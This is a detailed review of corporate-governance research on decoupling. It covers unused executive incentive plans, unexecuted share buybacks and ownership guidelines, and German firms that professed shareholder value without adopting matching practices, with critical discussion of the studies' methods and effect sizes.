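But a chief executive powerful enough to persuade the directors not to make grants could probably also persuade them not to appoint a separate chair, with or without the plan. Westphal and Zajac controlled for the board's power with an index combining directors' shareholdings, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive, and the proportion of outsiders, but such an index captures only part of a chief executive's influence. They argued that adoption satisfied investors who would otherwise have demanded reform, and the apparent effect of unused plans was stronger at companies where institutional investors owned more of the shares. However, among companies without a new plan, higher institutional ownership did not significantly increase the likelihood of appointing a separate chair, so the study provides little direct evidence of the pressure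 that adoption was supposed to relieve.

The evidence is weaker that companies with unused plans increased their ratio of outside to inside directors by less than other companies did. The estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error, and it counts as significant because Westphal and Zajac tested only for a negative effect, which sets a lower bar than testing for a difference in either direction.

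As with share prices, the apparent effect was stronger when firms gave the shareholder explanation. Unused plans with the explanation were associated with 86 percent lower odds of separating the jobs, while the estimate for those without it was not significant. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall estimate, since one would expect the coefficient for all unused plans (−0.825) to lie between those for unused plans with the explanation (−1.948) and without it (−1.021). The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

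### Could investors have known?

An investor who read the proxy statement carefully could have seen that the company had adopted a plan and had not announced any grants. But investors probably did not know that a company that made no grants at the start would never make any. Seeing this pattern required following many companies for years, and Westphal and Zajac did not publish their first study of unused plans until 1994, three years after the last adoption in the 1998 sample. They did not assume that investors of the time knew how often companies left plans unused.

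The equal gains do not by themselves show that investors were naive. Investors may have known that half of all plans would go unused without knowing which ones. If a used plan was worth 4 percent of the share price and an unused one was worth nothing, adding 2 percent for each plan would have been correct on average, and the actual gains were close to that. But this explanation requires investors to have ignored the grants, which companies announced in the same document as the plan. It also implies that share prices should have fallen at companies with unused plans as the months passed without awards, and risen at the others. The one-year returns show no sign of this, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

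Professional investors do not seem to have been more skeptical than others. Westphal and Zajac split the companies by institutional ownership and found significant gains for unused plans in both halves. In the appendix regression, a company with 10 percentage points more institutional ownership gained about 0.4 points more over the two days, whether or not it used its plan.

Skeptical investors may also have bought. In their 2001 paper on buybacks, Westphal and Zajac argue that an investor who suspects a program will never be carried out must still guess how others will react. If earlier announcements raised share prices, that investor can reasonably expect the next one to do the same, and buy. They add that financial economists were not pointing out that programs might go unimplemented, so other investors had little reason to suspect it. The argument is plausible, but share prices alone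 cannot show whether investors believed in a plan or expected others to believe in it. The argument also does not settle whether the gains fade with repetition.

### What other studies of incentive plans found

No one appears to have published a replication, reanalysis or correction of the 1998 study. In 2001, Westphal and Zajac described it as the only evidence on how the stock market responds when companies fail to implement governance policies.

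Other researchers have measured the market's response to incentive plans in general, without separating used plans from unused ones. Gaver and Gaver (1997), in *The Market Reaction to Changes in Compensation Contracts*, reviewed this work and found that most studies reported significant gains around changes in executive pay, but thought that problems of method prevented researchers from concluding that the pay changes had caused the gains. Gaver, Gaver and Battistel (1992) found no significant reaction to incentive plans. Raman Kumar and Parvez Sopariwala attributed this partly to the smaller companies in that study's sample. If they were right, the 2 percent gain may apply only to large companies.

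A proxy statement covers many things besides pay that could move the share price, but proxy statements do not usually move it. James Brickley examined a random sample of companies in 1986 and found that prices tended to rise after annual meetings but not around the mailing of the proxy statement. Westphal and Zajac chose the mailing date partly for this reason, and got much the same results when they used the date the Securities and Exchange Commission received the document.

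A more serious alternative is that investors were responding to news about the company's prospects. Morgan and Poulsen (2001) found that firms proposing pay-for-performance plans tended to perform strongly both before and after the proposal. Managers can choose when to propose a plan, so they may do it when they expect good results, and investors may take the plan as a sign of this. *The Performance of Firms Before and After They Adopt Accounting-Based Performance Plans* (2001) also concluded that adoption signaled better future performance. If so, a company could gain from announcing a plan whether or not it made grants.

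The signaling account fits used plans better than unused ones. Executives who expected profits to rise would want grants that pay out when profits rise, yet executives at 102 companies received none. Unused plans were also especially common after poor performance. Still, Westphal and Zajac's 1998 analysis does not compare the later profits of companies with used and unused plans, which would test the account directly.

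Evidence on whether the plans worked is mixed. Brockie Leonard and Mishra (1996), in *The Incentive Effects of Accounting Based Long‐Term Performance Plans*, compared the six years before adoption with the six years after. Adopters improved on every measure, but afterward they did no better than companies without a plan. If around half of the adopters never made a grant, an average over all of them would hide much of any benefit from actual use. Because companies choose whether to adopt, Flammer and Bansal (2017) compared shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, since the outcome of such close votes is nearly random. Company value and operating performance rose where the proposals passed. Investors in the 1980s may therefore have been right to value long-term incentives, even though many of the companies they rewarded never provided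 any.

### Ownership guidelines that executives already met

From the early 1990s, boards increasingly adopted executive ownership guidelines, which had the same stated aim. These guidelines require executives to hold a minimum amount of their company's stock, usually a multiple of their salary, so that they gain and lose along with other shareholders. In *All The Rage*, Van Bekkum and Zhang (2014) used proxy statements to show that the share of S&P 1500 companies with guidelines rose from about 14 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2010. The typical rule gave a chief executive five years to accumulate stock worth five times salary. Five times salary remains the usual minimum, and 84 percent of companies in a survey by NASPP, a trade association for stock plan professionals, required at least that much.

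Among chief executives whose time to comply with their company's stock ownership guideline had run out, the median held stock worth about 15 times salary, three times the usual requirement. About 80 percent met the guideline even without counting options and shares they did not yet fully own. Few companies said what would happen to an executive who fell short. In 2008 General Motors suspended its guidelines because of market conditions. Van Bekkum and Zhang found only one chief executive who fell below the requirement between 2006 and 2010, a period that included the financial crisis, and then bought a meaningful number of shares on the market. That executive's company had recently gone public.

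Van Bekkum and Zhang concluded that ownership guidelines raised neither executives' ownership nor shareholder returns, and that they spread mainly through directors who sat on several boards. By contrast, a 2002 study by John Core and David Larcker found that both executive ownership and performance improved at 195 companies that adopted guidelines between 1992 and 1995, after starting low. As with incentive plans, early adopters seem to have had a use for the policy that many later adopters did not.

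The results are easier to reconcile after accounting for whether the guideline required the chief executive to own more stock. *Stock Ownership Guidelines for CEOs* (Benson, Lian and Wang, 2016) found that ownership rose after adoption at companies that set the requirement above the chief executive's current holding, but did not change at companies that set it below. *Required CEO stock ownership* (Brisley, Cai and Nguyen, 2021) found that only a third of chief executives at large US companies fell short when their company adopted a requirement, so an average over all adopters consists mostly of chief executives who already met it.

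The third of chief executives who fell short of their companies' stock ownership rules increased their holdings. They also received larger grants of stock, which suggests that companies supplied some of the shares they required. This may be why Van Bekkum and Zhang found almost no one buying shares on the market. Findings differ on whether the extra ownership helped. Benson and colleagues found larger improvements in performance at companies whose chief executives had to catch up. Brisley and colleagues found that such companies cut research spending, borrowed less and diversified through acquisitions, and that their performance and market value declined.

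A company can follow its stock ownership guidelines without changing anything, so measuring decoupling by compliance alone can be misleading. If the requirement is a third of what the chief executive already owns, the company complies fully from the first day, and there is no gap between policy and practice. To tell whether such a policy changes anything, researchers also need to know what the company did before adopting it and what the rule allows. Shilon (2015), in *CEO Stock Ownership Policies*, examined the policies of S&P 500 companies and found that they generally let chief executives immediately sell virtually all the stock they owned. One reason is that some companies count shares the executive does not yet fully own toward the requirement, which leaves the executive free to sell the rest. Shilon also found that companies' public filings obscured this weakness, making it hard for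 shareholders to see how little the policies required.

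## Chief executive power and board ties as predictors of unexecuted buybacks

Companies whose chief executives had influence over the board were more likely to leave an incentive plan unused. In 2001, Westphal and Zajac tested whether the same was true of buybacks, which threaten executives' control over cash, whereas incentive plans threaten the certainty of their pay. They also tested whether companies learn to leave programs unexecuted from their own experience or from companies with which they share directors. Companies bought fewer of their announced shares when the chief executive was powerful, when companies with which they shared directors had left programs unexecuted, and when they had done so themselves. But the estimated differences are small, and their exact size is somewhat uncertain from the published tables.

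### Five years of purchases under 544 plans

Westphal and Zajac started with the large and medium-sized industrial and service companies in the 1985 Forbes and Fortune 500 lists and kept the 412 that had complete data on their boards, ownership, buybacks and finances. These companies did not differ significantly from the rest in sales, stock returns or market-to-book ratio (a company's market value relative to the capital shareholders have put into it). The 412 companies adopted 544 buyback plans between 1986 and 1990, and Westphal and Zajac tracked purchases under each plan for five years, which gave 2,720 yearly observations. The outcome they measured was the yearly purchase rate, which averaged 9 percent of the shares still available.

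Westphal and Zajac predicted each year's share purchases from the company's circumstances the year before. If a newcomer replaced a long-serving chief executive two years into a plan, the study matched the later purchases with a lower score for chief executive power.

Only companies that adopt a buyback plan can fail to carry it out, which can bias the comparison. If powerful chief executives accept buybacks only when investors press very hard, the plans at their companies would be unusual, and comparing adopters with one another would misstate how power affects execution in general. To correct for this, Westphal and Zajac used a two-stage method developed by the economist James Heckman. They first estimated how likely each company, adopter or not, was to adopt a plan in each year, based on the chief executive's power, the company's finances, the time since its last plan and the number of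 plans in the previous ten years. They then related purchases to the predictors among adopters only, adding the estimated adoption rate as a variable. This variable should account for any difference in how companies that were unlikely to adopt a plan carry theirs out.

The selection correction works well only if some variable affects adoption but has no direct effect on execution. The obvious candidates are the two variables describing a company's history of plans, but neither is ideal. For example, a company with several programs open at once may buy less under each, so the number of earlier plans could affect execution directly. The correction probably reduces the selection problem without removing it.

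The second stage also controlled for cash flow, debt and institutional ownership, some of which predicted purchases themselves, and for firm size, performance, industry and the chief executive's shareholding. The main results held when Westphal and Zajac left out tender offers, followed purchases for only two or three years, or controlled for calendar year or outstanding stock options.

### Four signs of power over the board

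No one can directly observe how often a chief executive prevails over the directors, so Westphal and Zajac combined four indirect signs of it into an index.

One component of the index of chief executive power is the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors' average tenure. A chief executive who has served longer than the board knows the business better and has had more time to build alliances, and new directors tend to defer to experienced executives in meetings. Another component is the share of the board appointed after the chief executive took office. A board seat brings fees and prestige, and at the time chief executives usually chose the new directors, who might then feel obliged to support them. The index also counts whether the chief executive chairs the board, since a chair is well placed to suppress dissent. Directors' shareholdings lower the score, because directors who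 own stock have votes of their own and lose money when management wastes cash.

Westphal and Zajac combined the four signs into one index using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the differences between companies on all four. The index has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.06, so a company that scores one point higher than another is about one standard deviation more dominated by its chief executive. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one company in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

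Two of the four signs increase almost automatically with time in office, because a chief executive who started fifteen years ago has outlasted most directors and appointed their successors. The index therefore partly measures how long the chief executive has held the job, which could affect buybacks for reasons unrelated to power. It also differs from the index in the 1998 incentive-plan study, which left out relative tenure and whether the chief executive chaired the board. Westphal and Zajac found much the same results when they treated the chair as a separate variable.

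### How they measured ties and track records

A board interlock exists when one person sits on the boards of two companies. For each company, Westphal and Zajac found the others to which it was tied in this way and which had adopted a buyback plan in the previous five years. They then averaged the proportion of announced shares that those companies had left unbought:

decoupling at tied firms = Σ(1 − Pᵢ) / N

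Here N is the number of tied companies with a plan, and Pᵢ is the proportion of its announced shares that company i bought. A company tied to three others that bought 80, 30 and 10 percent of their announced shares scores (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.6, which is close to the actual average of 0.59.

Westphal and Zajac calculated a similar score for companies connected indirectly, through the board of the same bank or other financial institution. Earlier research by the sociologist Mark Mizruchi had found that companies with ties to the same financial institutions behaved alike in politics, possibly because executives exchange news of current business practice on a bank's board. Westphal and Zajac also scored the tied companies' incentive plans by the proportion of reserved shares each company had not granted.

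A company's own record consists of the same two measures applied to its earlier buybacks over ten years and to its earlier incentive plans. Neither formula gives a value for a company with no earlier program. There must have been many such companies at the start, since the 412 companies had adopted only 148 buyback plans in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac do not explain how they scored these companies.

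### What went with lower purchases

The table shows how much less of the available shares a company bought per year, in percentage points, if it scored one standard deviation above average on each measure. The regression column comes from Model 1, which includes each measure separately, and each of its figures has a standard error of about 0.2. The last column uses the correlation between each measure and purchases, without controls.

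| Measure | Regression | Simple correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's power over the board | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Buybacks left unexecuted at directly tied companies | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Buybacks left unexecuted at companies tied through a financial institution | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Incentive plans left unused at directly tied companies | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Incentive plans left unused at companies tied through a financial institution | 0.2 | 2.0 |
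| The company's own earlier buybacks left unexecuted | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| The company's own earlier incentive plans left unused | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The effect of power is statistically significant, but not by much. The coefficient is −0.004 with a standard error of 0.002, and because both figures are rounded, their ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3. As in their 1998 study, Westphal and Zajac used a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it looks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

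The results for board ties are firmer. Companies bought back less stock if companies tied to them, directly or through a financial institution, had left buybacks unexecuted. They also bought back less if directly tied companies had left incentive plans unused, although indirect ties made no significant difference here. The finding about incentive plans is more interesting because a director cannot learn how to time share purchases from an unused pay plan. Westphal and Zajac argue that directors pass on the general idea that a company can adopt a program to satisfy investors and then not carry it out.

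Board ties by themselves were associated with slightly more buying, about 0.4 points more of the announced shares a year for each standard deviation, although Westphal and Zajac had expected well-connected leaders to feel less need to buy.

A company's earlier unused incentive plans predicted lower purchases in all four versions of the model, while its earlier unexecuted buybacks did so in only one. However, the two coefficients are −0.010 and −0.008, each with a standard error of 0.005, so the data give little reason to think that the two kinds of record differ. Westphal and Zajac suggest that companies may be wary of leaving the same kind of program unexecuted twice because investors might notice, which may still be true.

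### Power and precedent together

Westphal and Zajac expected examples of unexecuted programs to matter most to chief executives who could act on them. They tested this with interaction terms, which allow the effect of one variable to depend on the level of another. Model 4, the fullest regression, includes six interaction terms, one for each combination of the chief executive's power with the other measures, and five are significant and negative.

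Consider a company one standard deviation above average both on power and on unexecuted buybacks at directly tied companies. Its tied companies left 91 percent of their announced shares unbought, against the usual 59. Model 4 gives three reductions in its yearly purchases:

- from power alone: 0.004 × 1.06, or 0.4 percentage points
- from the tied companies alone: 0.022 × 0.32, or 0.7 points
- from the combination: 0.012 × 1.06 × 0.32, or 0.4 points

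The company therefore buys about 7.5 percent of the available shares in a year, compared with 9 percent for the average company. On an authorization of 10 million shares, that is 750,000 shares in the first year instead of 900,000. The chief executive's power alone accounts for less than half a percentage point of the difference.

The interactions also imply that a chief executive's power makes almost no difference without precedents. The estimated effect of power is practically zero when the directly tied companies had mostly carried out their buybacks (one standard deviation below average on decoupling, or 27 percent left unbought) and 0.8 points when they mostly had not. Similarly, a company's own record of unused incentive plans is associated with 0.9 points lower purchases under a powerful chief executive and no reduction under a weak one. These conditional estimates are less certain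 than the averages because several interaction terms are only about twice their standard errors.

The effects are large only in combination. A company one standard deviation above average on all seven measures would buy about 3 percent of its available shares a year. But the measures are nearly uncorrelated, so hardly any real company scores that high on all of them.

Westphal and Zajac argue that power changes a chief executive's relationship with directors but does not end it. In a 1999 study, Westphal had found that powerful chief executives sought their directors' views on strategy and worked with them more as advisers than as monitors. Directors at such companies can therefore still pass on what they have seen on other boards, but they are less likely to insist on a buyback that the chief executive does not want.

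### How large the effects are

The estimates in the table's two columns differ widely. In the regression, an additional standard deviation of chief executive power is associated with purchases 0.4 points lower, but the simple correlation implies 3.3 points, about eight times as much. The ratio for the other measures is between six and nine. Together, the seven measures explain less than 1 percent of the variation in yearly purchases according to the regression, but roughly 30 percent according to the correlations.

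Added controls can explain little of the seven-eighths drop in the regression estimates, because the variables are too weakly correlated to absorb that much of each other's effects. None of the seven measures has a correlation above 0.11 with any other, and their correlations with the financial controls are at most 0.18.

The cause must therefore lie in parts of the model that the correlation table does not cover. One is the industry controls. If companies in the same industry share directors and buying habits, controlling for industry would remove much of the relationship. Another is the term for the likelihood of adoption, which could overlap with any of the measures. The estimation method may also matter. Westphal and Zajac used generalized least squares, which allows for the similarity between a company's purchases in one year and the next. This can make the estimates depend less on lasting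 differences between companies and more on changes from year to year, and a board's balance of power changes slowly. The method can also give less weight to companies with erratic purchases, which are the ones that buy a lot. Without the original data, no one can tell which of these reasons matters most, or whether there is another.

The effects have the same signs in both columns, so the doubt is more about their size than their direction. By Westphal and Zajac's own regression, their claim that internal politics "predict strongly" the extent of decoupling is overstated. Even the full 1.5-point difference in the example above is only a tenth of the 15-point standard deviation of yearly purchases.

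### Did companies learn, or were they alike already?

Boards tend to choose directors from companies of similar size and outlook, often on the recommendation of the same bankers and lawyers. Two companies that share a director may therefore both leave buybacks unfinished because they face the same conditions or have similar leaders, even if the director never mentions buybacks. Controls for industry help only partly, because the two-digit industry codes are so broad that one covers both industrial chemicals and drugs.

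If tied companies were alike in some lasting way, those with many decoupling neighbors should also have left their own earlier buybacks unexecuted. The correlation table shows a correlation of only 0.03 between the two, and 0.04 for incentive plans. This is some evidence against lasting similarity, but tied companies may still have faced similar conditions at the time, such as a downturn that affected both.

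However, companies' own records are almost uncorrelated with those of their neighbors, which is also awkward for the learning account. Many board ties last for years, so if companies learned much from their neighbors, they should have done so during their earlier programs too, and the records should be similar. The lack of similarity fits the small effects in the regression better than the large ones implied by the correlations.

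Westphal and Zajac had no evidence of what directors told one another. They distinguished ties in which an executive or owner of one company sits on the other's board from ties in which the same outside director sits on both, so they could have compared the two, but they did not report separate results. Learning should be stronger through the first kind, because an executive knows whether a program was ever meant to be carried out. A better test would use ties that ended for unrelated reasons, such as a director reaching a mandatory retirement age.

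### What formal independence misses

The four signs of power describe a board's structure, which is weak evidence of who prevails in its decisions. A director appointed before the chief executive may be an old friend, and one appointed afterward may be a persistent critic. Westphal found in 1998 that when boards became formally more independent, for example by separating the jobs of chief executive and chair, chief executives sometimes responded with political maneuvering that reduced the board's power over decisions. Westphal and Zajac point out that this finding concerns changes in structure, whereas their index measures the level of structural power.

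If the index measures power inaccurately but its errors are unrelated to buybacks, the true effect of power is probably larger than the estimate, because such errors usually pull a coefficient toward zero. It would be a bigger problem if the index also measured something else, such as the chief executive's tenure.

*Share Repurchases and Board Independence* (Grosman and Amore, 2021) addresses a related problem. Companies choose their own boards, and they may appoint independent directors because of conditions that also affect their buybacks. Grosman and Amore therefore used an outside source of change, the Higgs report of January 2003. This review of corporate governance in the United Kingdom recommended that independent directors make up a majority of the board, and many listed companies followed the advice although it was not compulsory. Among 236 companies between 2000 and 2007, those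 that increased their share of independent directors more also increased their buybacks more. The result fits the idea that independent boards return cash that executives would prefer to keep.

The evidence is thinner than the method suggests, because the sample contains only 77 buybacks. The estimated effect is significant if the reform period starts in 2004 or 2005, but not if it starts in 2003 or 2006. In December 2003 British companies also gained the right to keep repurchased shares instead of canceling them, and companies with more independent boards may have used this right more. Grosman and Amore measured how much companies bought, not what share of an announced program they completed. A company that announces £100 million and buys £50 million scores higher on their measure than one that announces £20 million and buys all of it.

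### Later tests of power and track records

More recent US data suggest the opposite for one part of the index. Boamah and Banerjee (2024), in *The beguiling behaviour of narcissistic CEOs*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2018. When the chief executive also chaired the board, the odds that the company bought any of its own shares in a given year were about 47 percent higher, and the amounts were larger. Companies with more outside directors also bought more. Like Grosman and Amore, they counted purchases by all companies, including those with no program to complete, so the result for chief executives does not directly contradict the 2001 study. But if powerful chief executives were trying to hold on to cash, one would expect their companies to buy back less.

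A possible explanation is that chief executives' preferences had changed. Grosman and Amore cite research that links buybacks to executives with large stock option holdings and to companies trying to raise their earnings per share, which a buyback does by reducing the number of shares. An executive who benefits in these ways would want to carry out a buyback, and power over the board would make that easier. On this reading, power predicts whether a company does what its chief executive wants, and leads to unexecuted programs only when the chief executive dislikes them. This would be consistent with Westphal and Zajac's theory, which assumes such a dislike, but none of these studies measured what the chief executives wanted.

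Personality may matter separately from power. Boamah and Banerjee measured narcissism by the size of the chief executive's signature, as earlier researchers had done. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 14.9 percent greater likelihood of announcing a buyback and a 14.7 percent lower likelihood of making any purchases. Boamah and Banerjee suggest that such executives announce buybacks to show that they think the shares are underpriced and then prefer to keep the cash. People may reasonably doubt that signature size measures narcissism, but the findings fit the definition of decoupling, which is announcing a program without carrying it out.

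*Information disclosure, CEO overconfidence, and share buyback completion rates* (Andriosopoulos, Andriosopoulos and Hoque, 2013) comes closer to testing the 2001 predictors because it measures completion itself. It follows 400 announcements by British companies between 1997 and 2006, using the purchase reports that companies must file by the start of the next trading day. In 219 cases, the company bought nothing.

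They had expected chief executives with long tenure to complete less of their announced buybacks, since such executives can resist pressure from shareholders. Instead, completion was higher where the chief executive had been in that job longer, though the estimate is only marginally significant (t = 1.9) with all controls included. Completion was lower where the chief executive had been at the company longer (t = −3.5). Westphal and Zajac's index measures tenure by time as chief executive, which here works in the opposite direction. Chief executives who held more directorships completed more, which matches the 2001 finding that well-connected companies bought back slightly more.

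The tenure results deserve caution because Andriosopoulos and colleagues say in one place that long-serving chief executives complete more of their announced buybacks and in another that they complete less. One of their robustness tables also lists almost the same coefficients, down to the third decimal, for companies with and without earlier programs, which looks like a copying error.

In Taiwan, companies must carry out a buyback within two months and report the outcome within five days, so researchers can measure execution much more precisely. The short deadline also leaves less time for unforeseen events to interfere, which makes an unexecuted program more likely to reflect a choice. *Does Corporate Governance Quality Lend Credibility to Open-Market Share Repurchase Announcements?* (Wu, 2012) combined 12 governance variables into an index and found that a company's internal governance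 affected how much of its buyback it executed. After the buyback, managers increased their own shareholdings at well-governed companies and reduced them at poorly governed ones.

These later studies test parts of the power index or related governance measures, but none repeats the 2001 analysis or measures whether tied companies had carried out their own programs. The evidence that decoupling spreads through board ties therefore comes from the 2001 study. The nearest parallel is the spread of stock ownership guidelines, many of which required nothing new of executives, and which also spread mainly through shared directors.

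The company's own record has been a better predictor. Bonaimé (2012), in *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns*, found that US companies with higher completion rates in the past also had higher rates in their current programs. Andriosopoulos and colleagues found the same in Britain. Other things equal, they estimated that a company that had completed its previous program in full would be expected to complete up to 47 percentage points more of the next one than a company that had bought nothing. The actual difference is smaller, because the figure comes from a model that accounts for completion rates being limited to between zero and 100 percent. By contrast, earlier buybacks were among the weaker predictors in the 2001 study.

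A company that left past programs unexecuted may do so again without having learned anything from them, for example because the same person is in charge. Westphal and Zajac considered this and reported that earlier decoupling was almost unrelated to the chief executive's current power, with correlations of 0.02 for buybacks and 0.04 for incentive plans. They attribute this to changes of chief executives and directors between programs. Their reply holds only if the index measures power well, and it does not address other lasting traits of a company, such as unpredictable profits or a habit of announcing more than it expects to buy. Whether learning or a lasting trait explains the pattern matters little for predicting whether a company will carry out its next program.

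## German firms that professed shareholder value without practicing it

In the 1990s many large German companies announced that their main goal was now to raise shareholder value. This goal was much broader than a buyback or an incentive plan, where researchers can count the shares a company later buys or grants. Some of the companies changed how they judged their divisions, paid their managers and kept their accounts. Others changed little besides their annual reports. American investors mostly wanted buybacks and incentive plans, but the owners of German companies disagreed about whether shareholders should come first.

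### Who held power in German companies

Fiss and Zajac (2004) chose Germany for *The Diffusion of Ideas over Contested Terrain* because shareholders had traditionally counted for little there. The corporate law of 1937 required managers to run a company for the good of the enterprise, its employees, the citizens and the state. Companies relied heavily on bank loans, and the banks also owned large blocks of shares and voted the shares that small investors had deposited with them. A bank that earns its money from lending wants its borrowers to stay solvent and has little to gain from risks that might raise their share prices.

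Other companies, families and governments held most of the remaining large stakes. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, employees filled half the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees management. Many senior managers were engineers, who tended to see a company as a place that designs and makes products.

This arrangement came under pressure as foreign investors bought more shares in German firms. They owned 23 percent of Veba, a large, prominent corporation, in 1986 and 43 percent in 1991. Between 1990 and 1998 the government passed three laws to promote the stock market. The laws also made it easier to introduce stock options and international accounting standards.

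According to Fiss's *The Emerging Discourse of Shareholder Value Management*, the business press also pushed firms toward shareholder value. In 1991 *Manager Magazin* suggested that about 60 percent of the 180 largest listed companies earned less than the cost of their shareholders' capital. Veba's chief executive gave financial analysts T-shirts with the slogan "We do it for value." By 1996 the magazine joked that "every self-respecting management team now proclaims itself to be maximizing shareholder value."

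### Which companies made the declaration

Fiss and Zajac followed 112 of the largest listed German companies, which together made up over 80 percent of the German stock market's value, from 1990 to 2000. Two native German speakers read the annual reports. A company counted as having declared a shareholder value orientation only if it used the English term or the German *Unternehmenswertsteigerung* (increasing the value of the company). No company had done so in 1990, and more than 60 percent had by 2000.

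Fiss and Zajac then estimated how a company's owners and chief executive affected its odds of making a first declaration the following year. They sorted each type of owner's stake into five levels, divided at 5, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the votes. These thresholds matter in German law; an owner with 25 percent, for example, can veto some decisions. The table shows how one step up in ownership changed the odds of a declaration and, among companies that had declared, the number of shareholder-oriented practices they adopted. A figure of 2 means a doubling, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

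| Owner | Odds of declaring | Practices adopted after declaring |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that had themselves declared | × 9.6* | × 1.6* |
| Banks that had not | × 0.8 | × 1.2 |
| Non-financial companies that had themselves declared | × 2.9* | × 1.4* |
| Non-financial companies that had not | × 1.0 | × 0.9 |
| Governments led by pro-business parties | × 2.1* | × 0.5 |
| Governments led by pro-labor parties | × 0.9 | × 0.5 |
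| Families, third generation or later | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| Families, first or second generation | × 1.2 | × 1.3 |

Banks and companies influenced the firms they owned only if they had accepted shareholder value themselves. The bank effect came almost entirely from the three big commercial banks, Deutsche, Dresdner and Commerzbank, which had begun to care about the return on their shareholdings. But the ninefold figure rests on very little data. The published average and standard deviation imply that a bank that had professed shareholder value owned 5 percent or more of the firm in only about six of the 684 yearly observations. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 50.

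The idea of shareholder value developed in economics and law, and companies whose chief executive had a degree in either field were also more likely to declare a commitment to it. The difference was larger for younger executives. In the fullest model, such a degree multiplied the estimated odds of a declaration by about 17 for a 50-year-old and by less than 4 for a 60-year-old. That model fits 44 terms to about 60 declarations, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

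Several factors that economists had expected to matter, including reliance on the stock market, foreign sales and exposure to takeovers, had no significant effect on whether German firms declared a commitment to shareholder value. Neither did sharing directors with firms that had already done so. Board ties had predicted unexecuted buybacks in the United States, but the two findings are compatible because Fiss and Zajac tested whether declarations spread through shared directors, while the American study tested whether the failure to follow through did.

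### Judging a pledge that has no number

In 1997 the steelmaker Thyssen told its shareholders that "raising shareholder value will remain our overriding goal." The statement contains no amount and no deadline, so nobody can calculate a completion rate for it. Fiss and Zajac instead checked whether each company had adopted any of three practices that they considered consistent with the declaration:

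- a value-based management system, which judges each division by whether its returns exceed the cost of its capital
- a stock option plan for managers
- international or US accounting standards, which make it harder to hide reserves than the German rules did

They took the first two from annual reports and checked them with the companies that still existed in 2002. The accounting data came from a commercial database.

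They concluded that a significant number of firms had decoupled, adopting fewer than three of the practices or none, but gave no count in the text. In 249 yearly observations of companies that had professed shareholder value, 32 percent had a value-based system, 27 percent had a stock option plan and 26 percent used international accounts. The correlations between the practices imply that each pair occurred together in 15 or 16 percent of observations. For these figures to be consistent, all three must have occurred together in about 6 to 15 percent. Corrected for these overlaps, the averages imply that between 44 and 53 percent of observations had at least one practice and roughly half had none.

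This is a share of company-years rather than companies, so a company that professed shareholder value in 1996 and introduced stock options in 1999 counts as not practicing it in the years between. Fewer than half of the companies may therefore have done nothing in the end. American companies that did not use an incentive plan at the start never used it later, but a value-based management system can take years to build.

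The result also depends on which practices are on the list. In the United States, researchers would often add independent directors and a chair who is not the chief executive. Neither works as a test in Germany, where the law already keeps the chief executive from chairing the supervisory board and bars other company officers from sitting on it. Firms may also have adopted some of the listed practices for other reasons. Managers may welcome stock options whatever they think of shareholders, and a company may adopt international accounting standards because it hopes to raise money abroad.

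The list may also be too lenient. All three practices are formal policies that a company can adopt and then ignore. A company that calculated the value created by each division and ignored the results would meet the German study's standard for implementation. Westphal and Zajac treated a stock option plan as a formal policy whose use had to be shown, while in the German study having such a plan counts as implementation. Schnyder (2018), in *Investigating New Types of "Decoupling"*, complains that researchers often label the same thing a policy in one study and a practice in another.

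Lueg's (2008) doctoral thesis avoided part of this problem by measuring how sophisticated companies' value-based systems were, not only whether they had one. Companies that extended their systems had significant abnormal returns. But the thesis also found that the systems were more developed at some kinds of company, such as those with heavy capital investment and a stable environment, and suggested that full implementation may not benefit every company equally. A partial system might therefore be a sensible choice rather than a failure to follow through.

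### Owners who could check

Companies adopted more of the practices when the owners who wanted shareholder value could also monitor managers. Among companies that had declared a commitment to shareholder value, each step up in ownership by a bank that had made the same commitment was associated with about 60 percent more practices. This estimate is more reliable than the one for declarations, because such banks owned stakes in many more of these companies. Banks often had seats on the supervisory board, long relationships with the company and staff who understood its business.

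By contrast, ownership by governments led by pro-business parties doubled the odds that a firm would declare a commitment to shareholder value but did not significantly affect the number of shareholder value practices it adopted, and the estimated effect was negative. Fiss and Zajac had predicted this, since governments must also answer to employees and voters and have less reason to check on firms.

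The evidence on founding families is mixed. Companies in which the first or second generation held more shares were less likely to adopt any of the practices, which Fiss and Zajac interpret as a sign that these families opposed shareholder value. In the analysis of how many practices companies adopted, the estimate has the opposite sign and is not statistically significant.

Firms whose chief executive had a degree in economics or law used about 60 percent more shareholder value practices than other firms, before allowing for age. Fiss and Zajac did not measure the chief executive's power over the board, so their study can't show whether that power affects follow-through in Germany as it seemed to in the United States.

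In the American studies, decoupling settles a conflict between managers and owners by giving investors an announcement while executives keep control of the cash. A German company could also use decoupling to settle a conflict among its owners. It could announce a commitment to shareholder value to please a bank, while leaving its practices unchanged to avoid a fight with a founding family, a state government or its employees. Firms elsewhere face similar conflicts. An executive at a multinational chemicals company told Crilly and colleagues that "diverse opinions build conflicting values, and we can't manage everything from the center."

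The German evidence fits this account but does not test it directly. Fiss and Zajac estimated the influence of each type of owner separately and did not check whether companies were more likely to decouple when their owners disagreed. A better test would compare companies in which the same bank had a stake, with and without a founding family that had enough votes to block decisions.

### Wording the change for several audiences

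German firms that declared a commitment to shareholder value soon met public resistance. Daimler-Benz chief executive Jürgen Schrempp had promised "profit, profit, profit!" in his inaugural speech, and Germany's largest union, IG Metall, called him a "Rambo." Social Democratic Party chairman Oskar Lafontaine said companies' main goal should be social responsibility, and President Roman Herzog urged employers to think about more than shareholder value.

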